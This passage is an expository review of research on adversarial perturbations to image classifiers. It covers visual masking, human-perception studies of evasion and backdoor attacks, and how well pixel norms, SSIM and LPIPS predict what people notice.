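Even the chequerboard, which makes every neighbouring pair differ as much as possible, adds slightly less to the sum than a single white pixel on black, because squaring makes one large difference count far more than many small ones. But the sum measures only local roughness, so a photograph of gravel has a high value even without an attack.

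Papernot and colleagues thought darkened pixels were harder for the human eye to detect than brightened ones. This is probably because only the pixels in the stroke of an MNIST digit are bright enough to darken. A darkened pixel at the edge of the stroke looks like uneven handwriting, which wouldn't explain a white pixel far from the stroke.

### How texture hides a change

The same perturbation can be obvious in a clear sky and invisible in grass. Vision scientists call this masking, and it depends on how similar the perturbation is to the background and how strong the background is. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* demonstrates that a coarse pattern is harder to see on a coarse background than on a fine one. In *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (2026), patches of noise at four cycles per degree appear to have less contrast as background noise of the same frequency gets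 stronger.

Engineers use masking to estimate how much distortion an image can hide. *Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Color Sensitivity* gives a formula in which masking adds nothing to the visibility threshold in a flat area. It adds more as local contrast rises, but the increase slows once the contrast is high. Raising local contrast from 20 to 40 on the formula's scale multiplies the masking term by about 2.5, but raising it from 40 to 80 multiplies the term by only about 1.7.

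Faint noise is therefore easiest to see on a flat background, where nothing masks it. Dense attacks such as FGSM are exposed to this problem because they change flat areas by as much as textured ones. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that BIM, the iterated version of FGSM, leaves recognisable patterns in uniform areas, and that people who have looked at several examples quickly learn to spot them. The patterns depend on the network under attack. (Some attacks exploit masking by putting their changes in textured areas.)

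Texture helps hide a saturated pixel too, but the pixel often still differs strongly from everything around it. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* points out that visibility rises steeply at low contrast and then levels off, so reducing a change from 1 to 0.625 may not make it much less visible.

Luo and colleagues looked through a few hundred adversarial examples themselves to estimate roughly how large changes to photographs must be to become visible. Evenly spread noise became slightly visible at about 15 of the 255 steps. Changes from another attack, which clustered on the object, became slightly visible when the largest reached about 100 steps. The dense attack in the 784-value example, at 6.5 steps, is below the 15-step estimate, while the 32-value attack, at 159 steps, is above the 100-step estimate.

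The researchers based these figures on their own impressions, and they stress that visibility varies with the image and the network. At about that strength, the networks of the time still had the right label among their top five guesses for 10% to 20% of the images. With the attacks then available, some images could not be made to fool even undefended networks without a visible change.

### Why defended networks need larger changes

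Adversarial training removes the smallest perturbations that work. In the linear model, a network withstands every dense perturbation of up to ε per value if

m > ε × (sum of all |gᵢ|)

Training can achieve this by increasing the margin, flattening the gradients, or both. In the 784-value example, the margin has to exceed 1.23, instead of being 1, to withstand changes of 8/255. It has to exceed 9.8 to withstand changes of 0.25, the cap that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. A successful dense attack then has to shift every pixel by more than a quarter of its range, which is plainly visible.

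If all gradients are equal, the same defence also protects against sparse attacks. An attacker who moves pixels across their full range has to change at least 25 of them in the first case and at least 197 in the second. Unequal gradients weaken this protection. With equal gradients, a CIFAR-10 network that withstands changes of 8/255 to all 3,072 colour values should require at least 97 full-range changes, but σ-zero needed a median of 11 against a network trained on L-infinity attacks. The comparison is loose because such networks don't withstand every dense attack on every image, but it shows why a network can resist faint noise and still fail when a few pixels change completely.

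Two papers on attack design describe the same problem. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* says that defences require stronger attacks, which leave visible traces. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) says that imperceptible adversarial examples are challenging to make for robust networks. Its method, ATOS, penalises the largest change to control the perturbation. Against robust networks, the aim is instead to create a counterfactual explanation, a picture of what would have to change for the network to give a different answer.

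An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer also has to change the image more, even without a defence. In the 784-value example, the margin has to fall by a total of 5 for the wrong class to lead by 4 instead of just drawing level. A dense attack then has to change every value by 0.13, and a sparse one has to change at least 100 values.

### Between sparse and smooth

An ℓₚ norm with p between 1 and 2 offers a compromise between a few specks and noise everywhere. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine networks and four image collections. By DeepFool's formula, a pixel with twice another's gradient should change twice as much at p = 2, four times as much at p = 1.5 and about ten times as much at p = 1.3.

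For each norm, the researchers set the attack's strength so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They then measured the perturbations in two ways:

- For sparsity, they used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, and the Hoyer measure, which compares the L1 and L2 norms. Both are 0 when every value changes equally. For 32 equal changes among 784 values, the Gini index is 0.96 and the Hoyer measure is 0.83.
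- For smoothness, they checked how much the perturbation altered when they blurred it or removed its finest detail, and how well they could predict each pixel from its neighbours.

Smoothness increased with p up to about 1.4 and then levelled off. Sparsity generally decreased as p rose, but it peaked around 1.3 instead of at 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute this peak mainly to their use of one attack at p = 1 and another for all higher values. The best compromise between the two was usually at a p between 1.3 and 1.5, close to 1.3 for convolutional networks such as ResNet and generally higher for transformers. The study measured both properties with formulas and did not test human viewers, who might prefer a different compromise.

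Adversarial training made the attacks less sparse. The researchers retrained the networks on batches in which three quarters of the images had been attacked, choosing p at random between 1 and 2 for each attack. Afterwards, attacks with p close to 1, which should be the sparsest, had to change almost the whole image. They conclude that adversarial training protects particularly well against sparse perturbations. But the count includes every changed pixel, however slight the change, so we can't tell from it how many of the changes were large enough to see.

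The result probably also depends on which attacks the network is trained against. Shirian and colleagues found a different pattern in an ImageNet transformer trained against L-infinity attacks, which are dense. Their version of Auto-PGD fooled it on 20.8% of images without a cap, but even the loosest cap they tried, 64/255, eliminated more than a twentieth of the attack's successes. On this network, the attack relied on large changes to single values. A second attack, SLIDE, succeeded on only 6.0% of images without a cap, and a cap of 4/255 did not reduce that rate.

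## What do people notice when they are tested?

Papernot and colleagues showed handwritten digits to 349 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. Some participants saw unaltered MNIST digits, and others saw digits in which JSMA had turned varying numbers of pixels white.

| Digits shown | Recognised as digits | Named correctly |
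|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | – | 71% |

The 14.29% threshold is 112 of the 784 pixels, the most that JSMA was allowed to change. Successful attacks changed only 32 pixels on average, so the typical attacked digit was well below the threshold.

These questions test whether a digit is still recognisable. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless cite participants' correct answers as evidence that people cannot perceive the perturbation. But they never asked whether anything looked odd, and someone who notices thirty white specks around a 7 will still answer "7".

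Another 203 participants saw digits with changes of different strengths. When the attack changed pixels by up to 0.7 of the full range, participants named the digits about as accurately as unaltered ones. With full-range changes, accuracy was 90% for brightened pixels and 90.5% for darkened ones. Papernot and colleagues had suspected that darkened pixels were harder to see, but these figures can't show whether they were right, because a viewer can name a digit whether or not the changes are visible.

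The paper calls the experiments preliminary. Its three groups add up to 461 people, not 349, perhaps because some took part more than once.

### Twenty attacks under three viewing conditions

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) asked people whether they noticed the changes. They ran 20 attacks, in 23 settings, on six image collections: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, German traffic signs and three sets of coloured digits. Ten were evasion attacks, such as FGSM and JSMA, which alter an image to fool a trained model. The other ten were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model or its training images so that the model gives a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain trigger, such as a small black-and-white square.

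Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire used one of three viewing conditions:

- **Side by side:** viewers saw the original and the altered image together and said whether they looked identical.
- **With references:** viewers saw three clean images from the same collection, then judged single images as benign or suspicious.
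- **Alone:** viewers judged single images without any references.

The side-by-side condition tests whether a change is imperceptible, while the other two test whether the altered image is unsuspicious.

Liu and colleagues had planned to use Mechanical Turk but gave up on it after 200 questionnaires, because the workers called about half of the image pairs different, whether the two images were identical or completely unlike. This raises a question about Papernot and colleagues' data, which came from the same service several years earlier. Their participants can't have been answering at random, though, because they named 95.3% of the digits correctly, and guessing among ten digits would have given about 10%.

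The table gives the share of images that the students flagged:

| Images | Side by side | With references | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, average | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Noise-based evasion attacks | 62.0% | 49.4% | 49–61% |
| Local patches (backdoors) | 92.7% | 89.0% | 89–92% |
| Changes to the whole image, such as colour filters | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
| Clean images | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

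(For noise-based attacks and patches seen alone, Liu and colleagues give only a range.)

The noise-based evasion attacks include FGSM, BIM, PGD, Auto-PGD and DeepFool. Those that need a limit on how much each pixel value can change used 8/255, or 8 steps out of 255. Liu and colleagues conclude that people notice noise this strong. Luo and colleagues had estimated that evenly spread noise in photographs becomes slightly visible at 15 steps, nearly twice as much. The display may explain part of the gap, because Liu and colleagues enlarged the smaller images to four times their size, which makes fine noise coarser and easier to see.

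The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack was much harder to notice, with a detection rate of 23.3% when images were shown side by side. It searches for the smallest change that works, so it doesn't change every image by the full amount allowed.

One backdoor attack uses an Instagram colour filter as its trigger. Students flagged 98.6% of the filtered images when they saw the original alongside, and only 33% to 39% without it. Filters visibly change a picture, but many genuine photographs have them too.

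### Better eyesight or more suspicion?

Detection rates rose from 62.2% to 67.9% when viewers had no reference images. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common claim that people who don't know a dataset are easier to fool. But the share of clean images that viewers flagged rose about twice as much, from 12.5% to 23.7%. The researchers note that viewers without references were more inclined to call an image suspicious.

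Psychologists separate these two effects with a sensitivity score called d′:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A viewer who flags altered and clean images equally often has a d′ of 0. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 1.5 with references and 1.2 without. By this rough calculation, viewers without references flagged more attacks but were worse at telling them from clean images.

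False alarms also matter for judging the least visible attacks. When viewers saw the images alone, they flagged 32.6% of those altered by WaNet, a backdoor attack that slightly warps the image. This was only about nine percentage points higher than the rate at which they flagged clean images. With reference images, the gap was about five points.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the images. For ImageNet photographs, it stayed below 5.5% in every condition. For MNIST-M, which places digits on patches of photographs, it was 30.3% with references and 48.8% without. Many of the small benchmark images already have blurs and unnatural edges, so viewers suspect even the unaltered ones.

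The visibility of real attacks also depends on the image's content. Noise was harder to spot in complex ImageNet photographs than in simple pictures, as expected from research on masking. On synthetic digits with clean backgrounds, viewers detected most attacks at a high rate, regardless of the kind of change.

### Does changing fewer pixels help?

Liu and colleagues also calculated how well 24 measures of image difference matched the detection rates. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the attacks have the same order on both lists, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table shows the four norms:

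| Norm | All attacks, side by side | All attacks, with references | All attacks, alone | Noise-based attacks, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The negative correlations for L0 mean that attacks changing fewer pixels tended to be easier to detect. But none of the three correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which with 23 settings requires a value above about 0.41 or below about -0.41. The trend comes largely from the difference between backdoor patches, which are very conspicuous but change only 1.5% to 14% of the pixels on average, and noise-based attacks, which are much fainter but change at least 65%.

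Among the noise-based attacks alone, the correlation is strongly positive, at 0.74 with references and 0.60 without. Sparser perturbations in this group tended to be harder to see, probably because they were also weaker. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack changes the fewest pixels of the group, about 65%, and its L1 norm is less than a sixth of FGSM's. Many of its changes are probably so small that they vanish when the software rounds the image to 256 levels. None of these attacks is sparse, so the correlation can't show what happens when an attack changes 0.1% of an image.

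L-infinity has almost no correlation with detection among the noise-based attacks, probably because many of them share the same cap. (Other studies were built to test such measures, and use more suitable images.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks with a very small L0 norm are more likely to escape notice. Their correlations across all attacks don't support this, but they have some evidence for a narrower claim, since viewers found the small patches harder to spot in ImageNet photographs than in smaller images.

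The study doesn't include JSMA, SparseFool, the one-pixel attack or any other sparse evasion attack. Its sparsest cases are four-by-four squares of black and white pixels, designed to be a strong feature that a model will learn. The eye can add up the effect of 16 adjacent changed pixels, so each pixel of a scattered perturbation may be less visible. But twenty scattered pixels give the viewer twenty places to notice a change. The detection rates for the squares therefore can't be used to estimate those for a sparse evasion attack.

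There is little direct evidence on whether people notice sparse evasion attacks. Papernot and colleagues showed participants one such attack but asked only about recognition. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* presents SparseFool images with different numbers of changed pixels, and describes the sparsest changes as imperceptible or easy to ignore and some of the denser ones as clearly detectable. These descriptions are a researcher's impressions from looking at examples, with no participants and no clean images mixed in.

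### Showing that people can't tell

A low detection rate alone doesn't show that a change is imperceptible. *SSTA* (2023), which proposes an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, reports a test with just over 20 people. They had 100 seconds to compare each altered image with its original, and they reported no change in 88.98% of their answers. *SSTA* concludes that most participants couldn't tell the images apart. But they did report a change in about 11% of answers, roughly twice the 5.2% that Liu and colleagues found for identical pairs. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different people in different conditions. A proper test needs to include clean images in the same experiment and set in advance how small a difference counts as none.

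*Scooter* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for testing whether people notice unrestricted attacks, which make changes meant to look natural without limiting the size of the perturbation. Participants rate single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the researchers compare the average ratings of altered and clean images.

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two averages are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. If the data don't, there may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to find one. Fazlija and colleagues instead use an equivalence test, which assumes that the averages differ by more than a set margin, in this case 0.2 points. Only data that rule out a larger gap in both directions count as evidence that people can't tell the images apart.

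Suppose clean images score 0.05 points higher than altered ones. In a large study, the standard error (the typical chance variation in that gap) might be 0.05. The gap is three standard errors below the upper limit of 0.2 and five above the lower limit of −0.2, so the test confirms equivalence. With a ninth as many participants, the standard error would be about 0.15, and the gap would be only one standard error below the upper limit. That is too close to the limit to show equivalence, even though the small study didn't detect a difference.

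To decide how many participants they needed, Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 from the 61 to 74 people in each of their first three experiments. The average rating of clean images had a standard deviation of only 0.026 to 0.036 across these groups, so they settled on 50 participants per attack. These figures probably underestimate the variation, because groups of 50 drawn from 61 people share most of their members. Correcting for the overlap roughly doubles the figures, to about 0.06, which is still less than a third of a 0.2 margin.

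### Who gets to take part

Most of the Scooter procedure is concerned with the quality of the answers. Fazlija and colleagues recruit through Prolific, a service for online studies, and screen the participants in several steps:

1. Participants take a colour-blindness test with five images, and a single mistake excludes them.
2. They see six pairs of images and have to identify the modified one in at least five.
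3. They rate 50 clean and 50 altered images, without being shown both versions of the same picture on purpose.
4. Six attention checks are mixed in, such as a badly corrupted picture or a photograph with a written instruction to choose a certain rating. Failing two excludes the participant.

In the first experiment, 74 of 128 recruits passed the screening. Seventeen failed the colour-blindness test, although all the recruits had told Prolific they weren't colour-blind. Some were probably careless, since many failed to choose the option for "no digit visible". The study takes about 18 minutes and costs roughly £215 per attack.

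Researchers also have to decide how much to tell participants about the attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveys people about noise at four strengths from 1/255 to 8/255. It first shows them a clean image and one attacked at 8/255, so they know what kind of noise to look for. Fazlija and colleagues instead made their practice images by hand in a photo editor, so that participants wouldn't learn the marks of a particular attack.

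### Six attacks that people could spot

Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people for six attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Three attacks change an image's colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Attack | Method | Rating of altered images | Rating of clean images | Gap | Attempts that fooled the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
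| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 42.8% |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92.2% |

None of the attacks passed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin, so there is little doubt that people can tell the images apart. Failing the test wouldn't prove this by itself, just as failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality.

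Ratings of clean images also varied with the attack. They averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in four experiments but 0.59 when the altered images came from AdvPP. People become less sure of clean images when altered ones are harder to spot, so a single rating of clean images can't serve as the baseline for every attack.

Natural Color Fool fooled the network most often and was the most obvious to people, while AdvPP fooled it least often and was the hardest to spot. The pattern didn't hold for every attack, since DiffAttack fooled the network more often than cAdv but had a smaller gap. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, gave negative ratings to at least 88% of the altered images from four attacks, but to only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o only as a preliminary check.

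The choice of network probably made the attacks easier to notice. Fazlija and colleagues picked one that resists small perturbations so that the attacks would have to make larger changes, and they acknowledge that the altered pictures in the original papers look less conspicuous. The same attacks might be harder to notice if they targeted an undefended network. The study doesn't cover sparse attacks, but its procedure would work for them.

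### Errors at a glance

As well as being noticed, a perturbation might push a viewer towards the same wrong answer as the network. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They attacked ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one it wasn't made for. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges to imitate the eye's lower resolution away from the centre of gaze.

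Thirty-eight people each saw a picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that cut short their visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 of 255 steps. The researchers chose this limit so that the changes would be noticeable, but someone with time to look would still recognize what the picture showed.

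People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on clean ones. That could simply be because noise makes a picture harder to read, so Elsayed and colleagues added two controls:

- They turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. This keeps the strength and texture of the noise but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People still made more mistakes with the upright version. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage (p < 0.001), but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).
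- They showed a picture that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards "dog" or "cat". Both available answers were wrong, so worse image quality alone shouldn't favour one of them. People chose the class that the attack was aiming for more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. (The cap here was 40 steps.)

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reanalyzed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found that errors increased by four to nine percentage points compared with the upside-down version. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.66. Cohen's d is the average difference divided by the spread between results, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

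The noise may cause part of this effect by covering a useful detail, such as a cat's ear, that the upside-down version would leave visible. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and these people still made slightly more errors with the upright version (13.5%) than with the upside-down one (8.9%).

### A bias too weak to feel

Researchers disagreed about whether people and networks see the same things in adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could predict a network's labels for many kinds of images, including television static and altered digits. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that the agreement was weak and that people were partly guessing from superficial features such as colour. When Dujmović and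 colleagues controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell nearly to chance.

Veerabadran and colleagues designed their main experiments to detect a much weaker influence, with caps of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and no time limit. About 390 people took part in each. They saw two altered versions of the same picture and had to say which looked more like a certain class. The table uses cats as an example, and the last column covers all four caps:

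| The two versions | Question | Choices above 50%, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, altered to be more or less cat-like to networks | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 |
| Another object, altered towards "cat", and the same with the perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 |
| Another object, altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 5 to 7 |

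Each comparison makes up for a weakness in another. In the first comparison, an image might look more cat-like only because the attack has sharpened it. Mirroring matches the strength and texture of the noise, but viewers found the mirrored versions less distorted, so it took a further test to show that they weren't choosing by distortion. With the two-target pairs, people's answers changed with the question even though the images stayed the same, which a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures can't explain.

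With a cap of two steps, people made the predicted choice in 52% of the two-target trials. A network that the attack hadn't used made it in 85.3%. Cohen's d was about 0.2 in each comparison. If each person's 96 real trials were split evenly between the four caps, 52% is about 12.5 predicted choices out of 24, where guessing would give 12. The researchers could detect such a small bias only because they had hundreds of participants.

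Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People still made few mistakes when asked what a single image showed, even with perturbations of up to 16 steps. These results are compatible with the near-chance agreement that Dujmović and colleagues found, since a shift of a few percentage points would be easy to miss in a smaller study.

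In a further experiment, people compared perturbations from transformers and convolutional networks, both at 16 steps. They preferred the transformers' perturbations as examples of the target class, with a large effect size of 0.91. These perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges, although that correlation was weak (0.16).

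All these perturbations came from iterated sign attacks, which change most of an image's pixels. A few saturated pixels carry much less of the fine structure along edges, so they may not bias people in the same way. Both research teams suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more trustworthy, but they tested only judgements about animals and objects.

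## Can a formula predict what people will see?

Most attacks keep the norm of the perturbation small, on the assumption that people won't notice the change. But a limit on the norm can allow changes that people notice or exclude changes that they wouldn't.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, found both errors with the common limit of 8 steps out of 255 per value. On a photograph of a panda, people typically noticed FGSM's noise at 4 steps, well within the limit. On a photograph of a cat, they typically didn't notice a change to a block of 8 by 12 pixels until it reached 35 steps. The Inception v3 classifier already classified the cat as a lynx at 20 steps. A defence built for a limit of 8 doesn't cover larger changes that people still don't notice.

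### What a norm leaves out

If a 28-by-28 image is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it one pixel to the left and filling the gap with white turns one column of 28 pixels from black to white. Few people would notice. But 28 white pixels scattered over the black half of the original image would show up as specks. Both changes have an L0 norm of 28, an L2 norm of 5.3 and an L-infinity norm of 1. Every other Lp norm is also the same for both, because these norms depend on the sizes of the changes and not on where they are.

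Shifting and rotating a real picture slightly can change almost all of its values. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had altered this way to fool a network. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the L2 norm of the change was at least 15.8. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.7.

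Conversely, Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that removing just a few important edges or corners can greatly change what people see while keeping the norm small.

### Misreading pictures within the limit

Sharif and colleagues tested how reliably people still see the same thing in an image when the perturbation's norm is small. They ran a separate study for each of three norms, with 399 people in total. In each study, one group labelled unaltered images, a second labelled images altered to fool a network, and a third labelled images altered to mislead people as well, with perturbations about the same size as the second group's.

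For the L0 study, the researchers used JSMA for the ordinary attacks, and a team member made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. For the other two studies, they used gradient attacks and steered them towards or away from a close visual match with the original.

| | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation | 4.9% of pixels (attack), 4.5% (edited by hand) | 6 | 0.1 |
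| Correct labels, unaltered | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Correct labels, altered to fool the network | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| Correct labels, altered to mislead people too | 3% | 57% | 36% |

The hand-edited digits looked like other digits. Participants rated their confidence in their answers at 4.2 out of 5 for these digits, compared with about 3 for the misleading CIFAR-10 pictures.

The CIFAR-10 limits allowed large changes. An L2 norm of 6 is equivalent to changing every value by about 28 steps, and an L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about 26 steps, compared with the 8 that most researchers use now. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people may be impossible to fool at lower limits. The MNIST result is harder to dismiss, because JSMA changed slightly more pixels than the person with the photo editor.

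Like Papernot and colleagues' experiment, the study tests only whether pictures stay recognisable, not whether the changes are invisible.

### Turning up a change until it shows

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) objected in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* that people notice a change long before it is large enough to make them label the picture differently. They looked for the just-noticeable difference, the point at which a viewer first sees a change.

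Participants started with an unaltered 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Each press of the right arrow key strengthened the perturbation by one step, and each press of the left arrow key undid a step. Participants submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. They did this for ten kinds of perturbation per photograph. Two were the noise from FGSM and PGD, and the other eight moved selected values towards the middle of the range by equal amounts. The researchers excluded 26 of the 68 participants for failing attention checks, leaving 42 for analysis.

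If people judged difference by some norm, every just-noticeable change to a photograph would have the same norm. The table shows the typical results for five perturbations of the panda, with the norms that follow from them on the 0–255 scale:

| Perturbation | Values changed | Noticed at (steps) | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red values of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 | 16,600 | 976 | 380 |
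| All colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 | 8,900 | 526 | 205 |
| Central square, 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 184,000 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 2,548,000 | 4,920 | 613 |
| FGSM noise | nearly all | 4 | 1,069,000 | about 2,070 | about 258 |
| **Largest divided by smallest** | **931** | **14** | **285** | **9.4** | **3.3** |

(L3 is the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes. The "noticed at" column is also the L-infinity norm.)

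L1 gives too much weight to the number of changed values, so it scores whole-picture changes far too high. L-infinity ignores that number, so it scores scattered-pixel changes too high. L3 falls in between, so it comes closest to what people see. In the 2019 analysis, which covered all the judgements on each photograph, L3 also varied less than any other measure tested.

But no choice of norm can fit the data fully. If a perturbation changes s values by a steps each, its p-norm is

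a · s^(1/p)

When two perturbations change the same number of values, every p-norm predicts that people will notice them at the same strength. The first two rows of the table contradict this. Participants noticed changes to whole pixels at about half the strength needed for changes to the red values alone. On the cat, they noticed 288 changed red values at 37 steps when the values were around the eyes, but at 62 steps when they were scattered at random.

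Another prediction failed for the central square. It changes fewer values than the whole-picture perturbation, so it should need a stronger change to be noticeable, but people noticed it at a weaker one. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white panda.

The 2020 paper reports the mismatch as a ratio. It takes the distance for each kind of perturbation at the strength where a quarter of participants had noticed the change, then divides the largest distance by the smallest, so a perfect measure would give a ratio of 1.

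| Measure | Ratio on the three photographs |
|---|---|
| L1 | 24,000 to 84,000 |
| L2 | 46 to 163 |
| L3 | 6 to 20 |
| L-infinity | 17 to 24 |
| Earth mover's distance | 23,000 to 80,000 |
| 1 − SSIM | 16,000 to 256,000 |
| L2 distance between outputs of Inception v3's last hidden layer | 329 to 704 |

(Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's.)

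L-infinity did slightly better than L3 on the panda, so L3's lead is uncertain. The largest ratios also depend heavily on an extreme test in which only one red value changed. About half the participants never noticed that change, even at 128 steps, the experiment's maximum. This doesn't show that a one-pixel attack is invisible, because a saturated pixel can change by twice as much, and in all three colours.

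Three photographs are a small sample, and participants could look back at the original at any time, which someone inspecting a single suspicious image can't do.

### Comparing structure instead of pixels

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images instead of single pixels. Engineers designed it to measure the damage done by image compression. For each window, it multiplies three factors:

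SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] · [2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²)] · [c / (σσ′)]

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the window in the two images, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the pixel values, and c is their covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns rise and fall together. The full formula adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero. The factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

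SSIM can account for some masking. If an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 without changing the average brightness, SSIM falls to about 0.97 in a textured window with σ = 0.2 and to about 0.67 in a smoother window with σ = 0.05.

SSIM can still give a low score to images that look alike and a high score to images that look different. Sharif and colleagues calculated an SSIM of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, the SSIM was 0.95. Adding plain noise to the original photograph gave a lower score, 0.87, although the noisy copy still showed the same person.

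Averaging is a particular problem for sparse perturbations. With the seven-by-seven windows that Sen and colleagues used, a single changed pixel falls in at most 49 of 85,849 windows, so even a conspicuous speck barely changes the average. This probably contributed to SSIM's very high ratios in their study.

### When simple formulas do well

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, got much better results from formulas. They attacked 12 ImageNet photographs with six gradient-based methods at five strengths each. In a laboratory, 18 people compared the 360 altered images with the originals and rated the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The table shows how well six of the 18 measures tested matched the average ratings:

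| Measure | Correlation after fitting a curve | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |

In Fezza and colleagues' rank correlations, L2 beat SSIM and came second only to MAD. For L2, these results don't support their conclusion that norms are unsuitable and that image-quality measures should replace them. PSNR tied with L2 because it is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale, so both put images of the same size in the same order. PSNR's advantage over L2 in the middle column comes from how well the fitted curve suits each scale.

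L2 can perform this well here yet fail in Sen and colleagues' experiment because the perturbations are so different. All six of Fezza and colleagues' attacks spread noise over much of the picture, and the noise ranged from invisible to strong enough to ruin it, so almost any measure that grows with noise strength will follow the ratings. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant and varied the number, position and colour of the changed values. Liu and colleagues' mixture of noise, filters and patches fell between these two, and so did L2's match with what viewers noticed.

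### Measuring distance inside a network

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Run both images through a trained image classifier, and record the outputs of several layers. At each position, a layer produces a list of numbers, one for each pattern it has learned to detect.
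2. Scale each list so that its L2 norm is 1.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Take the L2 distance between the two full sets of numbers.

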